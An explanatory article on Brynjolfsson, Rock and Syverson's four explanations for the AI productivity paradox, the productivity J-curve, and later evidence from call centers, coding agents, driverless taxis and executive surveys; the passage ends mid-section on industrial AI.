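# Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's four explanations for the AI productivity paradox

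## The puzzle of 2017 and the four explanations

The AI productivity paradox is the combination of fast progress in artificial intelligence with slow growth in measured productivity. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) set it out in a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They asked how machines could match people at more and more tasks while US productivity growth had fallen by half in a decade. They weighed four explanations, which they called false hopes, mismeasurement, redistribution and implementation lags. They saw a case for each but thought that lags had probably contributed most. In their view, the technology was real but had not yet spread widely, and firms had not yet built what they needed to profit from it. The final version appeared as a book chapter with the same title (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019).

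### Productivity and the Solow paradox

Labor productivity is output divided by the hours worked to produce it. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours has a labor productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it makes 1,060 loaves in 100 hours the next year, its labor productivity has grown by 6%.

That number leaves open where the extra loaves came from. Suppose the bakery also bought new ovens, so that its stock of equipment grew by 9%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after one subtracts measured growth in labor and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. If equipment makes up a third of the bakery's costs and labor two-thirds, then

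TFP growth = 6% − (1/3 × 9%) − (2/3 × 0%) = 3%.

The ovens account for half of the gain. The rest is a residual, often called the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow, and it may reflect a better recipe, a better shop layout or a miscount of the ovens. It also moves with booms and slumps, so a bakery whose ovens are half idle in a recession will show lower TFP even if its methods haven't changed. Utilization-adjusted TFP corrects for this by allowing for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

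Solow also gave the paradox its name. In 1987 he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, started from that line and reviewed the proposed answers. One was that computers made up only a small share of the capital stock. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, had estimated the effect on growth. Information technology then amounted to about 10% of a year's national output and had taken some 30 years to accumulate. If it earned a return of 20%, it would have raised output by 2% over that period. That is around 0.06% of extra growth a year, far too little to distinguish from other influences on growth.

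The 1993 article also contains an early version of the 2017 list. Brynjolfsson sorted the explanations for the computer paradox into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement (firms buying technology they should not have bought, or using it badly), and leaned toward mismeasurement. In 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson replaced mismanagement with false hopes and favored lags.

### What the numbers showed in 2017

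US labor productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a slowdown in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had compiled figures. Average growth across the countries fell from 2.3% to 1.1%. The financial crisis could not explain the slowdown, since 28 of the 30 countries still showed one even without the data for 2008 and 2009.

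A slowdown of one and a half percentage points a year compounds into a large loss of output. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much larger the US economy would have been in 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace and people had worked the same hours. A cautious estimate was $2.7 trillion, or 15%, which is $8,400 for every person in the country. The published version, Syverson (2017), put the gap at $3 trillion or more. Any explanation of the whole slowdown has to account for a gap of about that size.

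AI, by contrast, was improving quickly. On ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labeled photographs, the error rate of the best image-recognition systems fell from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, about the human error rate on the same test. Speech-recognition error rates on a standard set of telephone recordings fell from 8.5% to 5.5% in one year. A neural network matched 21 dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer. Worldwide investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016.

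Many economists drew the gloomier conclusion from the productivity figures. Robert Gordon argued that US productivity growth had been declining for a long time and that 1995 to 2004 was a one-off burst produced by computers and the internet. The longer record gives this reading some support, because growth was also slow before the burst, at about 1.5% a year between 1974 and 1994. Tyler Cowen, in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), held that the United States had used up its easiest sources of growth. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that research productivity was falling in many fields, so each further step of progress took more research effort than the one before. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, also cut its ten-year forecast of labor productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5% a year.

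### False hopes

The simplest explanation is that the statistics are right and the optimism about AI is misplaced. AI might be useful in particular industries and still add little to productivity across the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw some support for this in earlier predictions that failed. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and people had been predicting for sixty years that fusion was twenty years away. In 1967, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

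Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made rough estimates of how much technologies that already existed in some form could raise productivity. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016, out of 122 million private-sector workers outside farming. If self-driving vehicles allowed 1.5 million drivers to do the same work, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers. Labor productivity would be 1.7% higher, which is 0.17 percentage points of extra growth a year over ten years. Call centers employed another 2.2 million people, and software that replaced 60% of them would raise productivity by about 1%, or 0.1 points a year over a decade.

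These sums show that a handful of applications could move the national figures, which is enough to resist outright dismissal, but not that AI would restore the growth of the late 1990s. The two examples together come to 0.27 points a year, less than a fifth of the slowdown, and they assume that the technology works and that firms adopt it within ten years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also conceded in a footnote that gains in one sector can fade in the economy as a whole. When a product becomes cheap to make but people do not want much more of it, spending moves to other sectors, and if productivity there grows slowly, overall growth suffers. The paper's remaining argument, that knowledgeable investors and researchers were betting on AI, is weaker because investors' optimism is half of what needs explaining and can hardly be used to prove that the optimism is sound.

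If false hopes is the right answer, productivity growth simply stays low while AI spreads, and the optimists eventually have to lower their forecasts.

### Mismeasurement

Perhaps the gains had already arrived, but the official figures did not include them. If so, the optimists were right about the technology, and at least part of the measured slowdown was not real.

The argument starts with gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods and services at their market prices. It leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. People pay little or nothing for search engines, social networks and online videos, yet they spend hours a day on them and presumably get something from them. The price indexes that statisticians use to remove inflation from sales figures can also miss improvements in quality. If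 a new phone costs the same as last year's but is much better, and the index ignores the improvement, real output looks smaller than it is.

Everyone in the debate accepted that official statistics understate growth, but they disagreed over whether the problem had become worse. An error of constant size lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it cannot produce a slowdown, and earlier decades also had large errors. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, noted that video recorders and cell phones entered the US consumer price index a decade or so after they went on sale, when their prices had already dropped by about 80%. They then recalculated productivity using better prices for computers, communications equipment and software and a broader count of intangible investment. This raised estimated growth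 more for 1995 to 2004 than for the years after 2004, mainly because the United States made more of its own computer hardware in the earlier period. As a result, the slowdown in labor productivity came out slightly larger than before. They also found a slowdown in industries such as manufacturing and retail, where statisticians measure output comparatively well.

Syverson came at the question from the size of the hole. His 2016 paper contains four tests:

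- Countries where digital technology matters more should show a larger apparent slowdown. Across some two dozen countries, neither household broadband access nor the weight of the technology sector bore any clear relation to how much growth had slowed.
- The unpriced value of the internet should come somewhere near $2.7 trillion. Most published estimates, carried forward to 2015, came to less than $150 billion. The largest came to $842 billion, and to reach it Syverson had to value nearly eleven hours of leisure a day for every person at the average after-tax wage.
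- If the missing output came from the industries that make and service digital technology, their real output would have had to grow by about 380% between 2004 and 2015, six times the recorded 64%.
- Companies that pay staff to make things they give away should push national income above national output, since the wages enter the accounts and the free products do not. US income did exceed output after 2004. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and the extra income consisted of profits, while labor's part had fallen.

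Syverson did not regard any one of these as decisive, and the second depends heavily on the value of an hour of leisure. Together with the reworked figures, they make it very hard to attribute most of the slowdown to free digital goods. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that people had become better off in ways GDP does not record. Byrne and colleagues accepted that claim, and grouped the benefits of Facebook or a search engine with those of watching television or playing soccer with one's children. In their view, people produce these benefits for themselves in their free time, and GDP is not meant to count them.

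All of this evidence concerns smartphones and the internet. AI was used so little in 2017 that nobody could have tested whether its benefits were missing from the statistics. If they were, better measurement would reveal growth that had already happened, and the gap between actual and measured growth would be largest where people used AI most. The optimists would then be right even if growth never sped up later.

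### Redistribution

A technology can be very profitable for the firms that own it and do little for everyone else. In their 2019 chapter, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this possibility "concentrated distribution and rent dissipation". Under this explanation, the technology works and the statistics are roughly right, but the private gains don't spread to the wider economy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out that two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting and pricing online advertisements and automated trading of financial assets. Both are partly zero-sum. A trading firm that reacts to news a fraction of a second before its rivals earns money that would otherwise have gone to them. The rivals then buy faster systems to win it back, and all of the firms end up spending more on engineers and equipment while the economy produces about as much as before. Economists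 call this rent dissipation, meaning that competition for a gain uses up much of it. Leading firms may add to the waste by spending to keep others out.

There was indirect evidence that something like this was happening. The productivity gap between the top firms and average firms in the same industry was growing, the spread in profit margins had widened, and a few "superstar" firms were gaining market share.

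Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson did not think this settled the matter, because aggregate productivity is total output over total hours, regardless of who receives the proceeds. If one firm in an industry doubles its output per hour and the others do not change, the average rises. Concentration can therefore explain why a typical worker sees no benefit, but it can explain a weak aggregate only if waste cancels most of the gains. In his conference slides *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson (2018) objected that the story implies "huge amounts of dissipative activity", and no one had documented waste on anything like that scale. The widening gap between firms is also ambiguous evidence, since the same gap would appear if the leaders had merely learned to use a difficult technology sooner and the rest were going to catch up.

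A lasting gap between firm-level and aggregate results would support the redistribution explanation. In that case, as Brynjolfsson noted in 1993, firms that invested in the technology would do well and take customers and profits from firms that did not, while the industry or country as a whole would show little improvement.

### Implementation lags

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson preferred the only one of the four explanations in which the optimism about the technology is justified and productivity growth really has been poor. Both can be true because investors price what they expect a technology to do, while productivity figures measure what it has already done. The two move together fairly closely in calm periods, but they can diverge for years when technology changes quickly.

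Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave two reasons for the delay. An economy needs time to accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect aggregate productivity. It also needs complementary investment, the spending on processes, skills and further equipment without which the new technology does not pay, and firms often have to invent these complements before they can install them. The delay is longest for a general purpose technology, one that is used widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, because so much else has to change around it. Electricity is the standard example, and much of the chapter uses such precedents to argue that AI is also a general purpose technology.

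The lag explanation is hard to disprove with aggregate figures. During the lag, these figures look the same as they would if the hopes for AI were false, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson set no date by which the lag should end. But the explanation can also be tested below the national level. If it is right, firms should be spending heavily on reorganization and training, and those that have done so for longest should see the largest gains. Aggregate gains should follow at some point.

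More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues claimed only that lags were the biggest contributor, which leaves room for some uncounted benefits and some wasteful rivalry. Even false hopes and lags, which seem like opposites, can both be partly true, since AI could raise productivity late and by less than its investors expected. The question is largely how much each explanation contributes, and when.

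| Explanation | Is the optimism about AI correct? | Are the poor statistics correct? | Main difficulty | What one would observe later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hopes | No | Yes | A few existing applications could already add noticeably to growth | Growth stays low even after AI has spread widely |
| Mismeasurement | Yes | No | Earlier eras had uncounted benefits too, and the missing sum is very large | Better measurement reveals gains that have already happened |
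| Redistribution | Only for the firms that win | Yes | Requires waste large enough to cancel most of the gains | Leading firms gain, rivals lose, and the aggregate barely moves |
| Implementation lags | Yes, but early | Yes, for now | Looks the same as false hopes while the wait lasts | Heavy spending on reorganization, then gains in the firms that did it, then faster aggregate growth |

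## The case for implementation lags and the productivity J-curve, 2017 to 2021

The lag explanation makes sense only if a poor decade for productivity can come right before a good one. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson therefore started with the historical record before turning to technology.

### Past growth as a guide to the future

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took US figures from 1948 to 2016 and tested how well average growth over ten years predicted average growth over the next ten. It predicted almost nothing. For labor productivity the R-squared was 0.009, meaning that differences in one decade's growth accounted for less than 1% of the differences in the next decade's. The figure was 0.023 for TFP and 0.030 for utilization-adjusted TFP. The fitted line for labor productivity was

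next decade's growth = 1.95% + 0.086 × last decade's growth.

This line forecasts growth of 2.2% a year for the decade following the 2.8% growth of 1995 to 2004, and 2.1% for the decade following the 1.3% growth of the years after 2004.

A forecaster in 2017 therefore had little reason to expect the slump to continue just because it had lasted ten years. But the test is too weak to show that growth doesn't persist from one decade to the next. The ten-year windows overlap, so the 50 observations come from fewer than seven separate decades. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped the data by decade to allow for this, the margin of error around the 0.086 estimate ran from about −0.5 to 0.6, which is wide enough to include a fair amount of persistence. The line forecasts roughly the postwar average whatever happened in the last decade, so the case for growth above that average has to rest on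 the technology.

### General purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined the term "general purpose technology". The steam engine shows how one such technology leads to others. It first pumped water out of coal mines and later drove factory machinery, steamships and railroads. The railroads then needed standard time to run their schedules.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that AI could be a general purpose technology. Machine learning is good at prediction, and many tasks involve prediction. A driver predicts which way to turn the wheel, and a doctor predicts the cause of an illness. The systems improve as they collect data, and when one self-driving car meets an unusual situation, the whole fleet can learn from it. Better machine vision also makes other products possible. Self-driving cars became more feasible as the error rate in spotting pedestrians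 fell from one in 30 video frames to about one in 30 million. Most of this was still potential in 2017, and the argument is better evidence that AI resembled earlier general purpose technologies than that it would match their effects.

Such a technology takes time to affect national productivity figures partly because firms have to buy enough of it. Computers' share of US business equipment leveled off at about 5% in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Ten years earlier, it had been half that. So computers had only just become common when Solow remarked in 1987 that they could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

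Complementary investment usually takes longer still. In 1919, about thirty years after the electricity industry began moving to modern alternating current, at least half of US factories still had no electricity. Early adopters mostly used it to save on power costs. The larger gains came when managers replaced the factory's single central power source with a separate motor for each machine. They could then put machines wherever the work required, which made efficient assembly lines possible. The advantage looks obvious in hindsight, but existing firms had trouble seeing it because they were organized around the old layout and good at running it.

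Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2004), in *Computing Productivity*, found a similar lag for computers in 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994. The productivity gains associated with computer spending were small over one year and larger over longer intervals, peaking at about seven years. Seven years was the longest interval their eight years of data allowed, so the true peak may have come later. They attributed the delay to changes in how firms worked. A company that installs a large planning system, for example, almost always spends several times as much on redesigning its processes and training its staff as on the hardware and software.

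Whole industries can take longer than single firms to adjust to a new technology. In the late 1990s, when online shopping made up 0.2% of US retail sales, people expected it to transform retail. Two decades later its share was approaching 10%, and warehouse stores and supercenters had changed the industry more than online shopping had.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared US labor productivity since 1970 with the period from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and combustion engines were spreading. Both periods began with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by a decade of fast growth (1915 to 1924 and 1995 to 2004) and then another slowdown. In the earlier period, growth picked up again, to 2.7% a year between 1933 and 1940. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as evidence that one technology can raise productivity in several waves. But two cases are weak evidence of a pattern,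 and the Great Depression overlaps with both the second slowdown and the recovery. The choice of cases is also selective, since people remember electricity and computers as precedents because they succeeded.

Even the computer precedent is open to dispute. The usual starting point is the fall in US labor productivity growth from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, during a worldwide technology boom, as described in *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. On the lag account, the payoff came soon afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors looked for that payoff in US manufacturing in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014). They found only limited signs that industries that used computers heavily had raised productivity faster than others, and none after the late 1990s. Output in those industries had shrunk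 relative to the rest of manufacturing, and where productivity did rise faster, it was because employment had fallen even more than output. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms reorganize and then expand, but they don't rule out large gains in retail, finance and other services, which the study did not cover.

### Deriving the productivity J-curve

The delay described so far is real, since the gains do not exist until firms have done the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a second effect, which comes from the statistics. While firms build intangible capital, statisticians count the hours and equipment that go into it but not the asset that comes out, so measured productivity understates true productivity. Later, when the asset helps produce ordinary goods, the error reverses and productivity is overstated. Lawrence Summers suggested the name "productivity J-curve"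 by analogy with the J-curve in international trade, where a country's trade balance can worsen after its currency falls and improve only later.

The derivation needs five symbols:

- Y is measured output.
- I is hidden investment, the amount of uncounted intangible capital that firms build in a period.
- z is the price of one unit of that investment.
- K is the stock of hidden capital built so far.
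- r is the rental price of hidden capital, meaning what one unit of it contributes to output in a period.

Full output is measured output plus the value of hidden investment, or Y + zI. Writing Δ for the change from one period to the next, complete accounts would show

ΔY + zΔI = contribution of ordinary capital and labor + rΔK + true productivity gain.

Official accounts leave out both hidden terms. Statisticians take ΔY, subtract the contribution of ordinary capital and labor, and treat the rest as the productivity gain. What they get is the true gain plus rΔK minus zΔI. Dividing by output turns this into an error in the growth rate:

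error in measured TFP growth = (r × ΔK − z × ΔI) ÷ Y.

A negative error means that measured growth is too low. When a new technology arrives, hidden investment rises quickly from almost nothing while the stock of hidden capital is still small, so the z term tends to dominate and make the error negative. Later, investment levels off or falls while the stock is still growing, and the error becomes positive. Once both are constant, the error is zero.

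The formula contains the change in hidden investment, not its amount. If a firm spends the same uncounted sum on training every year, its measured productivity is too low, but the spending does not lower its measured productivity growth. Hidden investment lowers measured growth year after year only if it keeps rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrated the curve with an invented economy in which r is 0.12 and z is 0.3. They published its investment, capital and output for each period and a graph of the result, but not the errors themselves. Putting their figures into the formula gives the last column here, for a selection of periods:

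| Period | Change in hidden investment | Change in hidden capital | Output | Error in measured TFP growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14 | +15 | 10,500 | −0.02 |
| 2 | +65 | +80 | 11,025 | −0.09 |
| 3 | +80 | +160 | 11,576 | −0.04 |
| 4 | +60 | +220 | 12,155 | +0.07 |
| 5 | +30 | +250 | 12,763 | +0.16 |
| 7 | −80 | +140 | 14,071 | +0.29 |
| 9 | −50 | +50 | 15,513 | +0.14 |
| 12 | −10 | 0 | 17,959 | +0.02 |

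In period 2, for instance, the hidden capital added 0.12 × 80 = 9.6 to output, while the uncounted investment grew by 0.3 × 65 = 19.5, a difference of −9.9, or about −0.09% of output. In period 7, both terms raised the error because investment was falling while the stock was still growing. The error was (0.12 × 140 + 0.3 × 80) ÷ 14,071, or about 0.29%.

The sizes are arbitrary, but the shape means that the overstatements in this economy add up to far more than the understatements. Optimists about AI sometimes overlook this. Part of the later boom is the return on assets that firms had already paid for, but it appears in the statistics as better technology.

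### Two effects that resemble the J-curve

Suppose the bakery from the earlier example moves five of its 100 staff hours from baking to setting up an online ordering system, and its output drops from 1,000 loaves to 950. The bakery now owns something of lasting value that the accounts leave out. The J-curve applies because measured output has fallen, while true output may not have.

If they spend the five hours struggling with an unfamiliar oven and ruining bread, the drop in productivity is real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected something similar from self-driving cars. Manufacturers would need more engineers and build the first vehicles slowly, long before many drivers had left their jobs, so the economy might temporarily use more labor to provide the same transport.

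The mismeasurement explanation concerns uncounted consumer benefits, which, unlike uncounted capital, do not raise firms' later output. Free online recipes, for example, make people better off but do not help bakeries sell more bread later. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) set these benefits aside and studied only the output that firms give up to build uncounted capital.

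A real fall in productivity is harder to distinguish from unmeasured investment in practice. Bakery staff who ruin bread for a week may learn to use a new oven in the process, and that skill is a kind of capital. The J-curve paper's estimates include such adjustment costs along with deliberate investments.

### Estimates from stock-market values

Since the accounts do not record hidden capital, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from share prices. If a company has $100 million in recorded assets and investors value it at $150 million, the other $50 million may represent trained staff, better processes and other assets missing from its books. Using data on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, the economists estimated the market value associated with a dollar of each kind of asset. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value. A dollar of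 accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else they controlled for.

Because they had no comparable company data for computers and software, they relied on earlier work by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, who had found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. For their main results they rounded this down to $10, which implies $9 of hidden capital for every recorded dollar.

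The last step was to correct TFP growth. With some simplifying assumptions, including that hidden and ordinary capital grow at the same rate, the formula becomes

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital),

where η is hidden investment as a share of full output. If η is 5%, measured TFP grows by 1%, hidden investment by 10% and capital by 3%, then true growth is 0.95% + 0.35% = 1.3%.

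The results differed by type of asset. R&D is accompanied by a lot of hidden capital, but firms had invested in R&D at a steady pace for decades, so the correction was small. For computer hardware, the early part of the curve was over, and by the end of the period official figures slightly overstated growth. Software had the largest effect, and its hidden investment was still rising. Correcting for software alone raised the level of TFP at the start of 2017 by about 12%.

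Adjusted TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004. By the end of 2017 the gap was 15.9%, according to the journal version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021). The estimate in the first draft, from October 2018, was 22%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on method.

A gap of 15.9% sounds like an answer to the paradox, but most of it had built up before the slowdown began. Between 2004 and 2017 it widened by only about 0.3 points a year. The adjustment had added more than that in the boom years, when firms were rapidly increasing their spending on software:

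| TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
| Adjusted for hidden capital | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 |

The correction therefore makes the slowdown larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that they had assumed a constant amount of hidden capital per recorded dollar. If firms needed more of it in later years, the adjustment would explain more of the slowdown. In his workshop slides *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) concluded that the adjustment did not explain the slowdown. As with free digital goods, the measurement error could explain it only if the error had changed around 2004 in a way that lowered measured growth relative to actual growth.

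AI itself was too new to explain much of the slowdown in growth. In a rough calculation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US GDP growth of 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 with 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. The difference was about $107 billion of output in 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so each dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to account for the missing output. They found this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was several times smaller. However, under their own formula, hidden investment would have had to rise by roughly $100 billion every year, reaching more than $700 billion a year by 2017, to lower growth by that much throughout the period.

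None of this refutes the lag explanation, whose main claim is that the gains themselves come late. However, productivity growth fell around 2005, well before firms were spending much on AI. Delayed gains from AI can explain why growth had not recovered by 2017, but the original fall must have had another cause.

### Objections to the estimates and to the theory

The estimates assume that investors price companies correctly and that markets are competitive. A high share price can also reflect a bubble or monopoly profits. If it reflects monopoly profits, the hidden capital is actually the power to charge more, and the evidence fits the redistribution explanation better. The estimated value of a dollar of R&D also varied a great deal from year to year, which casts some doubt on a method that uses market value to measure what firms have built.

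Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answered this objection by citing earlier research, which had found that companies that combined computers with particular ways of organizing work had disproportionately high market values compared with companies that had only one or the other. A general bubble or simple market power would not obviously produce that pattern. They also repeated the calculations with $5, $3 and $2 of market value per dollar of computer capital instead of $10. For software, the gap was smaller but still grew over time. The direction of the correction is therefore fairly robust, but its size depends on one uncertain number from earlier studies.

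A more basic problem is that the theory gives no date by which growth should rise, so its supporters can explain low growth as continued investment and high growth as the returns on that investment. The precedents suggest a wait of about 25 to 30 years. If the wait began in the early 2010s, growth could stay weak until about 2040 without contradicting the theory.

The J-curve makes the theory somewhat easier to test because it requires hidden investment now as well as a payoff later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed that a technology does not qualify as general purpose at a given time if spending on it is not accompanied by economically significant intangible capital. Failing that test would count against AI well before 2040. Passing it would be weaker evidence, since investors might overvalue AI firms. A claim about timing makes the theory easier to refute, and productivity figures can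 contradict the claim made in 2026 that the payoff has begun.

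## What studies of workers, firms and consumers found, 2022 to 2026

### Drivers and call centers

In 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues forecast that self-driving vehicles would replace two million US drivers over ten years and raise labor productivity by 1.7%. Nine years later, driverless taxis are an ordinary service in some places. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reached 14 cities in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week that month, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

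The fleet is still tiny compared with the forecast. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If each car runs almost around the clock and replaces three full-time drivers, the fleet replaces 12,000 drivers, or 0.6% of the two million in the forecast, and adds about 0.01% to national labor productivity. The 20,000 cars Waymo reportedly plans to have would add about 0.05%. These estimates leave out Waymo's competitors, which would raise the total, and the remote operators and other staff the cars need, who would lower it.

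Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also hoped for savings on vehicles, since a typical car is parked 95% of the time and a shared driverless car need not be. Driving without passengers has offset part of that saving. Hubbard noted that Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

Driverless taxis therefore count against the false-hopes explanation as far as the technology is concerned, and they have spread slowly, as the lag explanation predicts. But the ten-year timetable was much too short. The 2017 paper cited a more cautious forecast by the economist Frank Levy, who expected self-driving technology to leave about 3% fewer long-distance truck drivers in 2024 than there would otherwise have been.

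The closest evidence for the call-center forecast, a gain of about 1% in national productivity, comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An assistant using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, read customers' messages and suggested replies that the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not.

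Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. When the software failed, agents remained more productive than they had been before using it, so they had apparently learned from it.

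An agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour can handle the same workload in 13% less time. If every US call center made that gain, the country would need about 290,000 fewer agents for the same work, and labor productivity would rise by 0.24%, a quarter of the forecast. The comparison is not quite fair, because the forecast was about software that answers calls by itself, while the study tested an early assistant for human agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also had no data on wages or on how many agents the company hired, so they could not tell whether the gain led to a smaller staff, better service or more business.

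The apparent size of the gain depends on the measure. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's human support agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The agents finished chats faster and received better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. The weakest agents again gained most. The top fifth received lower ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

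These two studies make it hard to argue that generative AI does nothing useful at work. A weaker version of the false hopes explanation is still possible, in which the gains are real but too small or too local to matter for a whole economy.

### Why faster coding did not mean much more software

If the bakery from the earlier example buys a mixer that makes dough 30% faster but keeps its old oven, it will not sell 30% more bread, because the dough will pile up in front of the oven. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found something similar in software companies.

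Chen and Stratton had records of about 300 million work events, including code changes, project tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. This isolates the effect of the tools only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without them.

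Coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, raised code output by 5% to 12% depending on the measure, but only one of the three estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks largely by themselves, had a clearer effect. Engineers using them added 30% more lines of code, saved 20% more changes and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review.

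But the number of finished tasks rose only slightly. The increase could be due to chance, and the data rule out one of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that tasks were getting bigger, based on estimates of how long each would take an engineer. The bottleneck was code review, in which engineers check changes before the firm uses them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Total employment did not change noticeably, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

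This result is good evidence for one part of the lag explanation, that a new tool raises productivity only after the work around it changes. Firms could, for instance, automate some of the checking or give agents smaller and clearer tasks. The result would become evidence for the false hopes explanation if review remained a bottleneck for years, or if clearing one bottleneck kept exposing another. The firms that adopted agents earliest should show which is happening, but the data run only to March 2026, and the agents have kept improving.

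### What executives reported

Software engineering is an unusually favorable setting for AI. The broadest evidence for the rest of the economy comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through central bank panels.

Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI, and in the United States 78% did. Yet 89% of executives said that over the previous three years AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. Yotzov and colleagues put these shares at "over 80%" in the first version of the paper.

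To average the answers, the economists counted a small gain as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero. This gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. That is not far from the 0.06% a year that Brynjolfsson calculated for computers in 1993, and similarly hard to see in national figures. The number is rough, since an executive is unlikely to notice a gain of half a percent, let alone attribute it to AI. But other evidence also points to small effects. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark up to 2024.

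One reason for the small effect is that a firm can count as an AI user while hardly using AI. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with AI, and 28% did not use it at all. Estimates of adoption vary widely for the same reason. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, 18% of firms were using AI in December 2025, compared with 78% in the executive survey. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing fast but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

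The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, almost five times the gain so far, and by 2.3% in the United States. They expected about half of the average gain to come from employing fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues point out that members of the same panels have predicted their own sales and hiring well one year ahead. That is some reason to take the forecast seriously, though next year's sales are much easier to predict than the effects of a new technology over three years.

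Both lags and false hopes can explain why most firms have AI but few have benefited from it. Light use favors lags, because 1.5 hours a week is unlikely to transform a company. The survey is harder to reconcile with a version of mismeasurement in which firms already produce far more with AI than statisticians record, since most of the people running those firms had not noticed such a gain.

### The dip in American factories

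The lag explanation also predicts that firms do worse before they do better. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data on manufacturers. They studied machine vision, equipment that predicts its own breakdowns and similar systems, all of which predate ChatGPT.

They estimated the early loss in three ways. Each figure is the change in productivity that went with one standard deviation more AI use, a typical difference between plants:

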